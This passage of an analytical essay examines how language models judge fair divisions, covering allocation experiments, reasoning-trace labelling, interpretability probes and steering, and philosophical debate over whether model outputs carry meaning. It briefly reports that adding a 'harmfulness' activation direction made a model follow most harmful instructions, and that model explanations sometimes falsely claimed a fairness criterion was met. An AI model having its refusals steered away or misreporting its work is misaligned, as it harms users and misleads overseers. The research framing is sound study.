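People and models ranked the criteria in the same order, with envy-freeness first, proportionality second and the other three roughly level. But people accepted the weaker three nearly half the time, while most models seldom did. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the study, accepted every envy-free share and almost none that fell below a quarter of the treasure. Nearly all the people and models accepted half the treasure and rejected the small shares, though DeepSeek-70B rejected 30% of the large ones.

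Models gave the same answer as the person they were paired with between 55% (DeepSeek-R1) and 67% (Phi-4) of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra matched 61% of the time, so the more capable models were no closer to people. No model could score 100%, because people disagreed with one another about the same shares.

Han and colleagues also tried to remove the disagreement by fine-tuning two models on 1,190 of the human answers, then tested them on 310 answers to different questions. Phi-4's agreement with people rose from 46% to 73%, but on the acceptability questions with all four shares visible it had learned to say yes every time, which was what most people said. Its higher score is therefore no evidence that it moved towards the human conception of fairness, since a model that always says yes isn't applying a conception. Gemma 3's agreement fell from 56% to 50%, and its accuracy on the swap questions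 dropped by more than 40 percentage points. Always giving the most common human answer to each question would have scored 81%. The researchers blame the small dataset and don't claim that fine-tuning can't work.

### Two questions or two tests

Averages over the five versions don't show how much the results depended on the version. The next table gives the estimated chance, for proportional allocations only, that a share was acceptable, or that the pirate kept it.

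| What the pirate saw | Question | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | Acceptable? | 94% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| All shares | Acceptable? | 99% | 94% | 41% | 57% |
| All shares | Keep or swap? | 44% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| All shares, others' values | Acceptable? | 81% | 38% | 25% | 24% |
| All shares, others' values | Keep or swap? | 24% | 31% | 95% | 25% |

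When the pirate saw all the shares but not the others' values, asking about swapping instead of acceptability sharply reduced acceptance among people and all three models. It is doubtful that keeping a share means judging it fair, so this drop may not show a change of conception.

The three models have the same figure in the third row, and in that version they also kept every envy-free share and no EF1 share. A pirate with no idea of fairness would do exactly this by taking the largest of the four totals, because the largest total is the pirate's own in every envy-free case, in no EF1 case and, apparently, in about 27% of the proportional cases. The answers fit envy-freeness perfectly because envy-freeness is defined by what people would rather have.

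DeepSeek-R1's 95% in the last row is a problem for the opposite reason. Once it could see the others' values, it made only 35% of the available swaps that would have benefited it at another pirate's expense, compared with 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra and 72% for people. It made 85% of the swaps that would have helped both sides. So DeepSeek-R1 often kept a share worth less to it than another pirate's, but it may have done so to avoid making the other pirate worse off or to avoid a refusal, rather than because it judged its own share fair.

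Survey participants seem to have treated the two questions as different. In Hosseini and colleagues' analysis, the size of a participant's own share best predicted whether they found it acceptable, and the gain from the best available swap best predicted whether they kept it. The researchers never asked whether a share was fair, because they thought people would understand the word in different ways. Several participants distinguished between acceptable and fair themselves. One commented that a share was acceptable, but "it doesn't necessarily mean that it was fair for the whole crew!"

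Hosseini and colleagues leave open whether the two questions measure different aspects of fairness or whether the question changes how people see their share. A third, simpler explanation is that people may have one view of what is fair, but answer the first question based on what they would accept and the second based on what they want. For example, someone can accept a salary as fair and still take a better-paid job.

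Han and colleagues found that replacing "acceptable" with "fair" lowered acceptance across the models, as did asking about the overall "allocation" instead of the pirate's "share". Acceptance changed less in the models with the most advanced reasoning. A model with a single conception of fairness could show both effects, since a share can be acceptable without being fair, and a division can treat one pirate well and another badly. These are probably the study's best questions for testing how a model interprets "fair", but there are no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

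### What reasoning traces add

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace often mentions a criterion. Han and colleagues collected traces from DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4, and used another model, GPT-OSS-120B, to label the main criterion in each.

When shown only the pirate's own share, all three models relied mainly on proportionality (75% to 100% of cases). When shown every share, they changed criterion with the question. Asked whether to swap, they mostly considered only their own payoff (65% to 97%). Asked whether the share was acceptable, they most often used proportionality when given only their own values (28% to 47%) and envy-freeness when also given the others' values (56% to 95%). The exception was envy-free allocations, for which the traces mostly used envy-freeness whatever the question was.

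Han and colleagues conclude that a model's criterion follows from what the question asks it to decide. The change between acceptability and swapping supports this, though we would also expect it if these are simply different questions. The change from proportionality to envy-freeness is more interesting because the question stays the same, but the sample prompts suggest that it comes from a difference in the arithmetic required. When the pirate knows only their own values, the prompt states the value of the whole treasure, so checking for a quarter of it takes one division. The samples that include the others' values omit that total, so the pirate would have to add up the four shares first, whereas comparing them for envy takes no arithmetic. Adding the total to those prompts would show whether the models changed their standard or just used the numbers they were given.

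The exception for envy-free allocations may partly come from the labelling. Along with each trace, GPT-OSS-120B received the question type and the criterion that the allocation satisfied, so its input showed which allocations were envy-free. The label could also depend on the result of a comparison. A pirate who compares all four shares might be labelled as reasoning about envy if he finds nothing better, but as pursuing a larger payoff if he does. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the traces and agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on 77.5% of them, but it received the same information. The researchers found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes named the criterion the allocation satisfied instead of the one in the text. Labelling the traces again without that information would be an easy check.

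Even a correct label describes only what the model wrote. A trace can influence the answer that follows it, but it can also be a rationalisation of an answer the model would have given anyway. Hosseini and Khanna found that models acting as planners often gave explanations that didn't match the objective they were supposed to pursue. In these explanations, the models compared values incorrectly and misused the definitions of the criteria. Claude made this kind of mistake when it falsely claimed to have satisfied EF1 in the case with two goods.

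A tester can learn more from traces by editing them. She could take a trace containing "my $65 is more than a quarter of $240", replace that sentence with "another share is worth $80 to me", and let the model continue to its verdict. If the verdict changes, the stated criterion probably matters to the answer. If the model accepts the share either way, the sentence didn't affect the verdict.

### Reasonable sensitivity and unprincipled switching

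A change in a model's verdict is reasonable if a relevant fact changed and a single conception of fairness, stated in advance, predicts that this fact would change the verdict. The same fact should then make the same difference in new cases. The change is unprincipled switching if no such fact changed, or if the fact counts one way in one case and the opposite way in another with nothing to explain the difference.

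GPT-5.6 Terra shows how a reasonable change can look like switching conceptions of fairness. Among the proportional, PROP1 and maximin-share cases, it accepted 33% when it saw only its own share, which is the rate it would have if it accepted every proportional share and rejected the rest. When it saw all four shares, it accepted 19%, so it seems to have replaced proportionality with a stricter standard.

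But someone who cared only about envy could do much the same. When everything is given out, an envy-free share is always proportional, so they could reject anything below a quarter of the total without seeing the other shares. A share worth a quarter or more may or may not leave them envious, and they could reasonably accept it until they find out. In the example with the trophy and the jacket, the other shares average about $54, so the pirate has no reason yet to object to $73. Someone stricter might refuse any share that leaves envy possible, which means any share worth less than half the treasure. Gemma 3 came close to this when it couldn't see the other shares, accepting 95% of large shares and 12% of proportional ones.

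Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted an estimated 57% of proportional shares when it saw all four shares and 24% when it also saw the others' values. Envy alone doesn't explain this difference, because what others think of their shares has no bearing on whether you envy them. A mixed conception might explain it, and so might the missing total.

The clearest evidence of unprincipled switching would be a model changing its conception of fairness in response to details that matter on no conception. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests moral judgment more broadly in this way. It adds irrelevant details and earlier conversations to a case, because a competent respondent should still pick out the same morally relevant features. It reports more encouraging results than most earlier research. A test of fairness has to choose its irrelevant details carefully, since even the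 pirates' ages may matter to someone who divides by need.

Han and colleagues' results contain a possible case of this sort that they don't discuss. In the main experiment, where models could see their earlier answers, Phi-4 accepted 63% of shares on the acceptability question when all shares were visible. In the fine-tuning experiment, which left out the earlier answers, Phi-4 mostly answered no to such questions before it was fine-tuned. What a pirate said about one treasure has no bearing on whether the pirate's share of another is fair. But the two experiments also used different software and different samples of questions, so a direct comparison would be needed to confirm that the earlier answers made the difference.

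DeepSeek-70B's answers are another reason to suspect that the conversation history affects the results. On the acceptability questions with all shares visible, more than half of the variation in its answers was between runs of ten questions rather than within them. The model apparently accepted shares much more readily in some runs than in others. Its average acceptance rates are the closest to people's, but they may not reflect a similarly tolerant standard in any single run.

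### Changes of setting, role and language

To check whether their results depended on the pirate scenario, Han and colleagues also tried scenarios with siblings, competitors, burglars and refugees. They report that the order of the criteria mostly stayed the same, but some models' thresholds changed a lot. When shown only its own share, Phi-4 accepted every proportional share of pirate treasure but only 27% of proportional shares of disaster relief for refugees. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the other way, accepting 7% of maximin-share cases with pirates and 43% with refugees, while Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed.

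A refugee could reasonably hold out for more because relief supplies meet needs, or settle for less because everyone is short of them. The refugee prompt changed both the people and the goods, so we can't tell from the results which mattered. Giving the refugees the pirates' treasure and the pirates the tents and food would separate the two effects. A model that judges by need should respond to the goods, whoever receives them.

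Telling a model what kind of person it is changed its answers too. Phi-4, told it was selfish and shown only its own share, accepted 3% of proportional shares, down from 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, told it was generous, accepted only 37% of the large shares, which it had always accepted before, and just over a third of the maximin-share and PROP1 cases, which it had always rejected. These changes fit the assigned characters. They also confirm that what is "acceptable" depends on what the person wants, since a generous person may find half the treasure too much. To learn about fairness, the tester should ask both characters whether the division is fair, because a selfish person can admit that it is and still refuse it.

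Studies that compare models' behavior across languages mostly measure something broader than fairness. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of older models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 units and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Players accepted 93.1% of proposals in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. Opening offers were also lower in Punjabi, averaging 38 units compared with 43 in English, which might account for the extra refusals. The Gujarati result is harder to explain that way because the average opening offer was about the same as in English, though the offers varied more. A refusal could reflect a stricter standard of fairness, a bargaining tactic or a misreading of the offer.

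*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) includes questions about justice and finds differences between languages that translation alone can't explain. Models scored highest in English, even when their answers were compared with moral judgments collected from speakers of the other languages. The models may have understood those languages less well, so the differences may come from misunderstanding the cases rather than from a change in their conception of justice.

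*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) used a more useful design, comparing moral ratings in nine languages. The ratings diverged more when a description left the institutional background ambiguous, and this extra divergence disappeared when the description stated that background. This suggests that the models filled the gaps differently in different languages. If a model recommends splitting the freelancers' $9,000 equally in one language and by hours in another, a tester could likewise state the hours, the needs and the agreement between the two partners in both versions. If the verdicts then converge, the language had changed what the model assumed about the case, but if they still differ, the better explanation is that the model switched conceptions of fairness.

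### Recipients and planners

As recipients, most of these models rejected shares that left them envious. As planners, earlier models often created a great deal of envy to raise the total. Models may be stricter about fairness to themselves than about fairness to others, but this is only one possible reading of the results.

The studies can't establish that a model's conception of fairness changes with the question, because they used mostly different models and tasks of very different difficulty. A model acting as a recipient compares four totals given in the prompt, while a model acting as a planner has to search through thousands of possible divisions. A simple habit of picking the largest number could also explain both results, since it would lead a model to give each item to whoever values it most when planning and to take the most valuable share when offered a choice.

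Hosseini and Khanna isolated the change of role better, using a version of the case with Ana, Ben and Cleo in which the planner is one of the three recipients. People's choices didn't differ significantly between the two versions. When the researchers assigned models to different recipients in the same case, the models sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes sacrificed their own share for the others. Under all the criteria in these studies, who chooses the division is no reason to change it, so the models' behaviour is better evidence of switching than the contrast between strict recipients and lax planners. By comparison, Cookson and colleagues found that planners were not very sensitive to the real-world context of the task.

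To separate the effect of the model's role from the effect of the question, a tester could keep the question fixed and change only the role. She would show the model the pirates' shares of $65, $80, $50 and $45, along with everyone's valuations, and ask whether the division is fair. In separate conversations, the model would answer as the pirate with $65, as the pirate with $80 and as an outsider. An egalitarian, a follower of envy-freeness and someone who cares only about the total would disagree about whether the division is fair, but each should give the same answer in all three roles.

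## Looking for separate conceptions inside the network

A model that gave the same verdict in all three roles could still have reached it through different conceptions of fairness, and its written reasoning would be an unreliable guide to which one it used. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine the calculations that produce its answers. They have found some evidence that models separate fairness from other moral concerns, such as care and loyalty. But the studies below treat fairness as one category, so they can't show whether a model separates equality from desert.

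### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations, and passes them to the next layer. One of the small models discussed below has 16 layers, each producing 2,048 numbers per token.

A linear probe tests whether the activations contain particular information. To build one for fairness, a researcher collects the activations for sentences about unfair treatment and for neutral sentences. She then finds a weight for each of the 2,048 numbers so that the weighted sum is high for the sentences about unfair treatment and low for the neutral ones. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds.

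The weights also define a direction in a 2,048-dimensional space, and moving the activations in that direction raises the probe's score. Researchers who describe a concept as a direction mean a direction of this kind. A simpler way to find such a direction is to average the activations for each kind of sentence and subtract one average from the other.

The usual measure of how similar two directions are is their cosine:

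cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two directions. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose the activations had only three numbers. The first rises with any talk of fairness, the second only with talk of equality, and the third only with talk of desert. If the equality direction is (1, 2, 0) and the desert direction is (1, 0, 2), their cosine is 1/5, or 0.2. The two directions are mostly distinct but share the first component, much as rival conceptions share a general concept. With (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1), the cosine is 0.96, and the model would barely distinguish equality from desert. With (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the cosine is 0, and nothing in the activations would connect them as ideas of fairness. But a cosine near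 0 can also mean that the probes found only noise, because two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

### One value in many languages

In earlier research, *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) compared directions for the same value in different languages. They used Google Translate to translate English examples of seven values, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness, into 15 other languages, then calculated a direction for each value in each language for three families of models. In LLaMA2-chat, whose training text was about 90% English, the directions for the other languages resembled one another more than they resembled the English ones. In BLOOMZ, whose training text had a more balanced mix of languages, the directions for the four languages with the least training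 text differed from the rest.

These differences don't show that a model's conception of fairness changes with the language. The results are averages over all seven values, and BLOOMZ may represent Chichewa sentences poorly on any topic, since Chichewa made up only 0.00007% of its training text. The fairness examples also came from a dataset about stereotypes, which has little to do with how to divide $9,000. The researchers showed that a direction found in English could change behaviour in other languages, but only for harmfulness. Adding the English harmfulness direction to the smallest LLaMA2-chat model made it follow about 94% of harmful instructions in other languages, up from 6%.

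Two studies from 2026 have since compared moral categories with one another, using English text.

### Six moral categories in small models

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied three small models from the research institute Ai2. The study used six categories from Moral Foundations Theory, the psychological theory behind the questionnaire that scores equality and proportionality. The categories are care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 40 pairs of sentences for each category from handwritten examples. Each pair had one moral and one neutral sentence, matched for length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson used 32 pairs per category to train a probe at every layer and kept eight for testing.

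The study distinguishes three possible patterns:

- **Collapse**: the cosines are near 1, so the model detects moral content but doesn't tell the categories apart.
- **Isolation**: the cosines are near 0, so the categories are distinct but have nothing in common.
- **Integration**: the cosines are in between, so the categories are distinct but related.

Nearly all the probes sorted the test sentences correctly. In the smallest model, the six directions had a mean cosine of 0.26 at a middle layer, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Fairness had a cosine of 0.29 with loyalty and with authority, 0.26 with care, 0.24 with liberty and 0.20 with sanctity. By comparison, six non-moral concepts, such as tense, topic and grammaticality, had a mean cosine of 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the moral categories are integrated.

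The difference between 0.26 and 0.013 is the best evidence for this, because both sets of probes used the same method and the same number of examples. When Reblitz-Richardson compared non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, instead of giving each sentence its own match, the mean cosine between those concepts rose to 0.53. A cosine therefore means little unless it is compared with cosines obtained by the same method. The moral categories may share emotion rather than morality, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal tend to be emotional. Reblitz-Richardson did not test this possibility.

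The directions are uncertain because each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences, so many different directions would have separated those sentences equally well. Reblitz-Richardson used 30 published vignettes, five per category, to check the results on a larger model. The fairness direction from the vignettes had a cosine of 0.14 with the fairness direction from the generated sentences. By comparison, the same method gave directions for *different* categories within the generated set a mean cosine of 0.41 at a nearby layer.

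Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive cosines between the two datasets as evidence that the directions reflect the model and not just one dataset. But on these figures, a category's direction seems closer to the directions for other categories in the same dataset than to the direction for the same category in the other dataset. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since five vignettes give a noisy estimate and this version used shared neutral sentences, which raise the cosines within a dataset. Even so, it is doubtful that the study has located a single fairness direction.

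The study is also a single-author preprint, and all three models are base models, trained to predict text but not to give advice.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of categories. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. If a model represented this dilemma as care plus authority, the dilemma's direction would lie entirely in the plane of those two directions. On average, only 12% of a dilemma's direction (measured by squared length) lay in the plane of its two categories, compared with 4% for the planes of unrelated categories. Dilemmas that shared a category also had more similar directions than those that didn't, with mean cosines of 0.27 and 0.20.

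The remaining 88% is whatever the two categories do not explain. Reblitz-Richardson interprets it as largely a representation of the conflict itself, but elsewhere attributes much of it to the difference in style between short statements and stories. The two categories usually contributed about equally, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as a sign that the model represents both claims without deciding between them. But the texts already mention both claims, and Reblitz-Richardson did not ask the model to decide. A better test would be to ask the model for a verdict and check whether the relative contributions of the two categories predict it.

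### The same categories in larger models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied seven base models, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the versions of them trained to follow instructions. The researchers used five categories, leaving out liberty, with about 200 short scenarios for each. A language model generated most of the scenarios, and experts reviewed them. The researchers calculated each category's direction by subtracting the average activations for scenarios that break only a social convention from the average for that category.

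They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by category. In the base models, posts about a category scored only slightly higher on that category's direction than non-moral posts did. In the typical base model, a random post about authority outscored a random non-moral post 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For loyalty, the weakest category, the figure was 56%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same posts to choose the layer with the clearest separation.

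All five categories were already detectable in the base models. Further training strengthened some and weakened others, with no consistent pattern across developers. Reblitz-Richardson's use of base models therefore casts less doubt on the existence of such directions than on the exact cosines.

Fairness was one of the less reliable categories. In three of the four Llama models, posts about fairness scored lower on the fairness direction than non-moral posts at some layers. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although Moral Foundations Theory traditionally groups fairness with care. Yu and colleagues suggest that training on human text and rewards for compliant behaviour may have drawn fairness, loyalty and authority together.

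They also looked for smaller components using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from tens of thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing. The researchers took the ten features closest to each moral direction at every fourth layer and found web pages that activated them strongly. GPT-5.1 then described what the pages had in common, and five people checked the descriptions.

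This method could have found separate features for equality and desert. Of the 68 features the researchers list, only four have the label "fairness". One responds to laws and institutional decisions, one to the ethics of business, one to moral talk about positive and negative attitudes, and one to the quality of scientific evidence. None resembles equality, desert or need. But the researchers searched only a few layers of four models, using 50,000 web pages, so this is only weak evidence that no such features exist.

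### Information that a model may not use

A probe can find information in the activations that has no effect on the model's answer, because later layers may not use much of what an earlier layer contains. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for tense worked perfectly, for example, but a model can distinguish past from present without using tense to decide who deserves more money.

This problem is particularly serious for conceptions of fairness. Tracking whether a speaker is appealing to need or to desert helps a model predict how a trade unionist's speech or a judge's opinion will continue. A model could therefore have a clear direction for need because it recognises the idea in other people's arguments, even if need plays no part in its own verdicts.

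Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activations and seeing what happens to the answer. Reblitz-Richardson removed each category's direction from one model, which affected text about that category more than text about the others. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, which grew with the amount added. But the study did not repeat the interventions with random directions, so the changes may partly come from disturbing the activations in any direction. The largest effects also came from pushing the activations well outside their normal range.

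Yu and colleagues give better evidence. While the models rated statements from the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, they added each direction to the activations or subtracted it, by up to a fifth of the activations' typical size. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and category, adding the direction raised the category's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, roughly in proportion to the amount. In the 11 models they checked, accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by at most 2.25 percentage points. Steering with the ten closest sparse features usually had at least as large an effect on ratings.

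The researchers chose the layer with the strongest effect in each case, so the result means only that steering worked in at least one layer. The ratings could also have risen because the direction made the model agree with statements of any kind. One experiment counts against that explanation. After the researchers corrected for a general tendency to agree, steering from authority towards care still changed answers to a different values survey in the predicted direction in 76% of cases.

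### Why these results don't separate equality from desert

The category in both studies is "fairness/cheating", and cheating is unfair on every serious conception. A freelancer who hides half of the fee from her partner gives him less than an equal share, less than he earned, perhaps less than he needs, and less than they agreed. If most of the scenarios are of this kind, the fairness direction comes from the standard cases that Dworkin's group agrees on, and is more likely to represent the general concept than any particular conception. Such scenarios could also help explain why fairness was so close to authority, since a cheat breaks a rule.

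The revised questionnaire has separate scores for equality and proportionality, but Yu and colleagues averaged them into one fairness score in their steering experiment. If adding the fairness direction had raised agreement with equality by half a point and lowered agreement with proportionality by the same amount, the average would not have changed. Reporting the two scores separately would show whether the direction favours either conception, and would probably not require any new steering.

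### A proposed experiment

The experiment below is a proposal for separating the conceptions directly. It requires a model with public weights or the cooperation of the developer.

The tester first writes verdicts that are identical except for the reason. Suppose each freelancer did half the work and needs $4,500 this month. They agreed to let a coin toss decide between two sealed proposals, and both proposals turned out to be $4,500 each. All four conceptions support that split, so the tester can write "$4,500 each is fair" and complete the sentence in four ways:

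- **Equality**: because there are two of them.
- **Desert**: because each did half the work.
- **Need**: because that is what each of them needs.
- **Procedure**: because they agreed to abide by the toss.

The tester pairs each verdict with one that gives an irrelevant reason, such as that the client paid on a Tuesday. Since the facts and the amount are the same, a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular figure. It could still succeed by detecting the word "work" or "need", so the test cases should express the reasons in other words. She should also include sentences about work and need in which there is nothing to share. She would want several hundred cases for each conception, covering wages, inheritances and household chores, with at least some written by people.

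She then trains a probe for each conception at every layer and calculates the cosines between the four directions. To interpret them, she needs to know how similar two directions for the *same* conception are, which she can measure by splitting the equality cases in half and calculating a direction from each half. If the two halves have a cosine of 0.4, and equality and desert also have a cosine of 0.4, the probes have found no difference between the conceptions. She could also use a set of non-moral reasons, matched in the same way, to measure how similar the directions for unrelated ideas are.

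Next, the tester gives the model the earlier version of the job, in which the woman's fair share is $4,500 by equality, $6,000 by desert, $3,500 by need and $7,200 by procedure. The prompt states the facts and asks only what split would be fair. She applies the four probes to the activations just before the model gives a figure. The facts mention hours and bills, so the probes for desert and need may respond to those details alone. She can correct for this by giving the model the same facts with a question unrelated to fairness, such as what the job was, and subtracting the probes' scores on that prompt from their scores on the original.

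If the desert score rises most in case after case, and the model recommends shares by work done, the model probably has a single conception. If the equality score rises most instead when the same facts appear in a message to a friend, the model is probably switching between conceptions. If both scores rise together and the recommended figure falls between $4,500 and $6,000, it may be blending the two. The model may also have only the general concept, in which case what the four directions have in common would become active without any one of them standing out.

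These patterns would only be correlations, so the last step is to intervene. The tester weakens the desert direction while the model considers the separating case and checks whether its recommendation moves away from $6,000. In other runs, she strengthens the equality direction and checks whether the recommendation moves towards $4,500. Random directions of the same size and the directions for care and loyalty should have much less effect. The model should still be able to report who did two thirds of the work. If it can't, the intervention has removed a fact about the case, and the change in the recommendation is weak evidence about fairness.

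If the verdict doesn't change, the model may not use that direction, or the same information may also be stored elsewhere in its activations or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The tester could train a new probe after each removal and keep removing directions until no new probe can identify the conception. If the model still recommended $6,000, the recommendation probably didn't depend on the representation of desert that the probes had found.

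## Whether a model inherits the meaning of "fair" from people who disagree

Even a complete account of the calculations behind a model's $6,000 recommendation might not settle what "fair" means in that recommendation. Many philosophers think a word's meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker, such as how other people use the word and how the speaker acquired it. If they are right, a model could use "fair" with a definite meaning that no probe would find in its activations. But the model learned from sentences written by people who disagree about what is fair, so it isn't obvious what meaning they could have passed on.

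### Elms, arthritis and a Swahili dog

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known example in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and had the same idea of both, roughly a large deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms. He explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which some people can tell the trees apart and everyone else relies on them.

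Tyler Burge applied the idea to thoughts in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). A man who has had arthritis for years comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same physical history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for that ailment of the thigh. His belief would be true there. Nothing inside the man is different, so the difference in what he means must come from the community.

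Philosophers call it deference when a speaker uses a word with the meaning it has for other speakers or for experts, even without fully knowing that meaning. A model might get the meaning of its words this way, and this wouldn't settle whether it has a mind. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, distinguishes between what words conventionally mean in a community and what a speaker is trying to communicate. He can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means the dog barks, and the sentence still has that meaning and is still true or false. A model's answer about the freelancers could likewise be true or false even if the model understood none of it.

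Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, makes a similar point within metasemantics, the study of what gives words and thoughts their meaning. He doubts that models' internal states meet the usual conditions for being thoughts about the world, because models owe most of their ability to predicting words. But he argues that producing a meaningful sentence is less demanding than having a thought, since a sentence belongs to a language that already exists.

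### How a model's words could inherit meaning

The most developed argument starts from Saul Kripke's account of names, in which somebody names a person and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Each new speaker has to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you don't meet this condition.

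In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that models can belong to such chains without having intentions. He says the chain needs "some kind of mechanism that ensures continuity" between earlier and later uses. People provide this continuity by intending to follow earlier speakers, while models provide it because developers design them to apply words as the training texts do. Koch extends the argument from names to words for natural and social kinds.

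Green agrees that models' words refer but rejects this explanation. He doubts that models apply words just as people do in the training texts, since people also use words to point out a red beach ball, apologise or give a warning. The causal account also doesn't cover words such as "not" and "every", which nobody introduced by naming something. Green relies instead on J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language, with some sensitivity to its grammar. If dust settled in the shape of "Mbwa anabweka", it would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the pattern. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings. Koch (2025) has since defended the causal account against him in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's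 names belong to human causal chains but accepts that its outputs can be meaningful and true.

Grindrod adapts two other theories. Gareth Evans held that a name belongs to a practice, a body of information that a community associates with whoever has the name. Producers can add to this information because they deal with the person directly, while consumers only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we still refer to him. Grindrod argues that models are consumers too, since they have evidently stored the information that goes with many names. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, mainly to settle which practice they were using when two people shared a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that something else, such as how the conversation continues, could settle which practice is in use.

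Ruth Millikan explains meaning by function instead of intention. People keep using a word because it benefits both speakers and hearers. A new use has the word's meaning if it descends from earlier uses and the word's function helps explain why the word was used again. An ant's trail that happens to spell a sentence doesn't meet these conditions, but according to Grindrod a model's output does, because training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to choose a word. He admits that the function explains a model's use of a word differently from how it explains a person's.

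### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models inherit no meaning at all. They claim that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that models can't have intentions of the right kind.

To support the claim about speakers, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is the kind of bat used in sport. What she said seems false, although her listeners would naturally interpret it in the sense that makes it true. So her intention must have settled what "bat" meant. "Malik is quite tall" depends on her intention too, because it is true of a boy of 130 cm only if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds.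 They extend this to every word, since any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. The intention doesn't have to be conscious; it is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal that explains why she said "bat".

They deny that models have even these implicit intentions. Text reaches a model as numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same number whether the writer meant the animal or the baseball bat. Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens. The same type of network can also process proteins or brain scans, so they see no sign that a language model represents its data as language.

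Hattiangadi and Schoubye also answer the appeal to deference. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, though Gödel actually proved it. If she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that she refers to Peano, but they think she does so only because she implicitly defers to the website. Reading it gave her a concept of Peano, and that concept explains her later use of his name. On their view, a model has no such concept and so can't defer.

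They also reject the proposal that a name in a model's output refers to the main cause of the information the model stores under that name. Millions of people share the name Muhammad. On that proposal, if a famous boxer were the main source of the training text about that name, the name would refer to the boxer even when the model was outputting a different Muhammad's credit score for him. They think model outputs seem meaningful only because readers supply a meaning, as readers would for the ant's trail.

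The argument about tokens is the weakest part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case. "Bat" starts out as the same list of numbers everywhere, but Grindrod explains that each layer of a current model then adjusts the list according to the surrounding words. The numbers for "bat" therefore become different in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket, and this difference can affect what the model writes next. That looks at least somewhat like a concept that explains an utterance. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that we could interpret any set of such numbers in many ways, but the same seems true of activity in Sita's brain.

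They also imagine a language, English*, with the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on texts in English* would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English and give the same answers. They use this to argue against the idea that models are sensitive to whether their output is intelligible. It is a weak argument against deference, because Burge's patient was also the same on the inside in both communities, and his word still meant something different in each.

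### Experts who disagree

If models can inherit meaning, "elm" is an easy case, because botanists agree about which trees are elms and the rest of us accept their judgment. But the people with the best claim to be experts on fairness, such as judges, economists and philosophers, disagree about it, and other people don't treat them as authorities on the word "fair". For example, the second freelancer would be unlikely to give up his claim to $4,500 because an economist told him that fairness means envy-freeness.

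Research on "equity" shows how far experts can disagree even within a small field. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) covers 202 papers, 141 from human-computer interaction venues and 61 from fairness venues. Only 54 of the papers (27%) defined equity. Definitions were more common in the fairness papers (24 of 61, or 39%) than in the human-computer interaction papers (30 of 141, or 21%).

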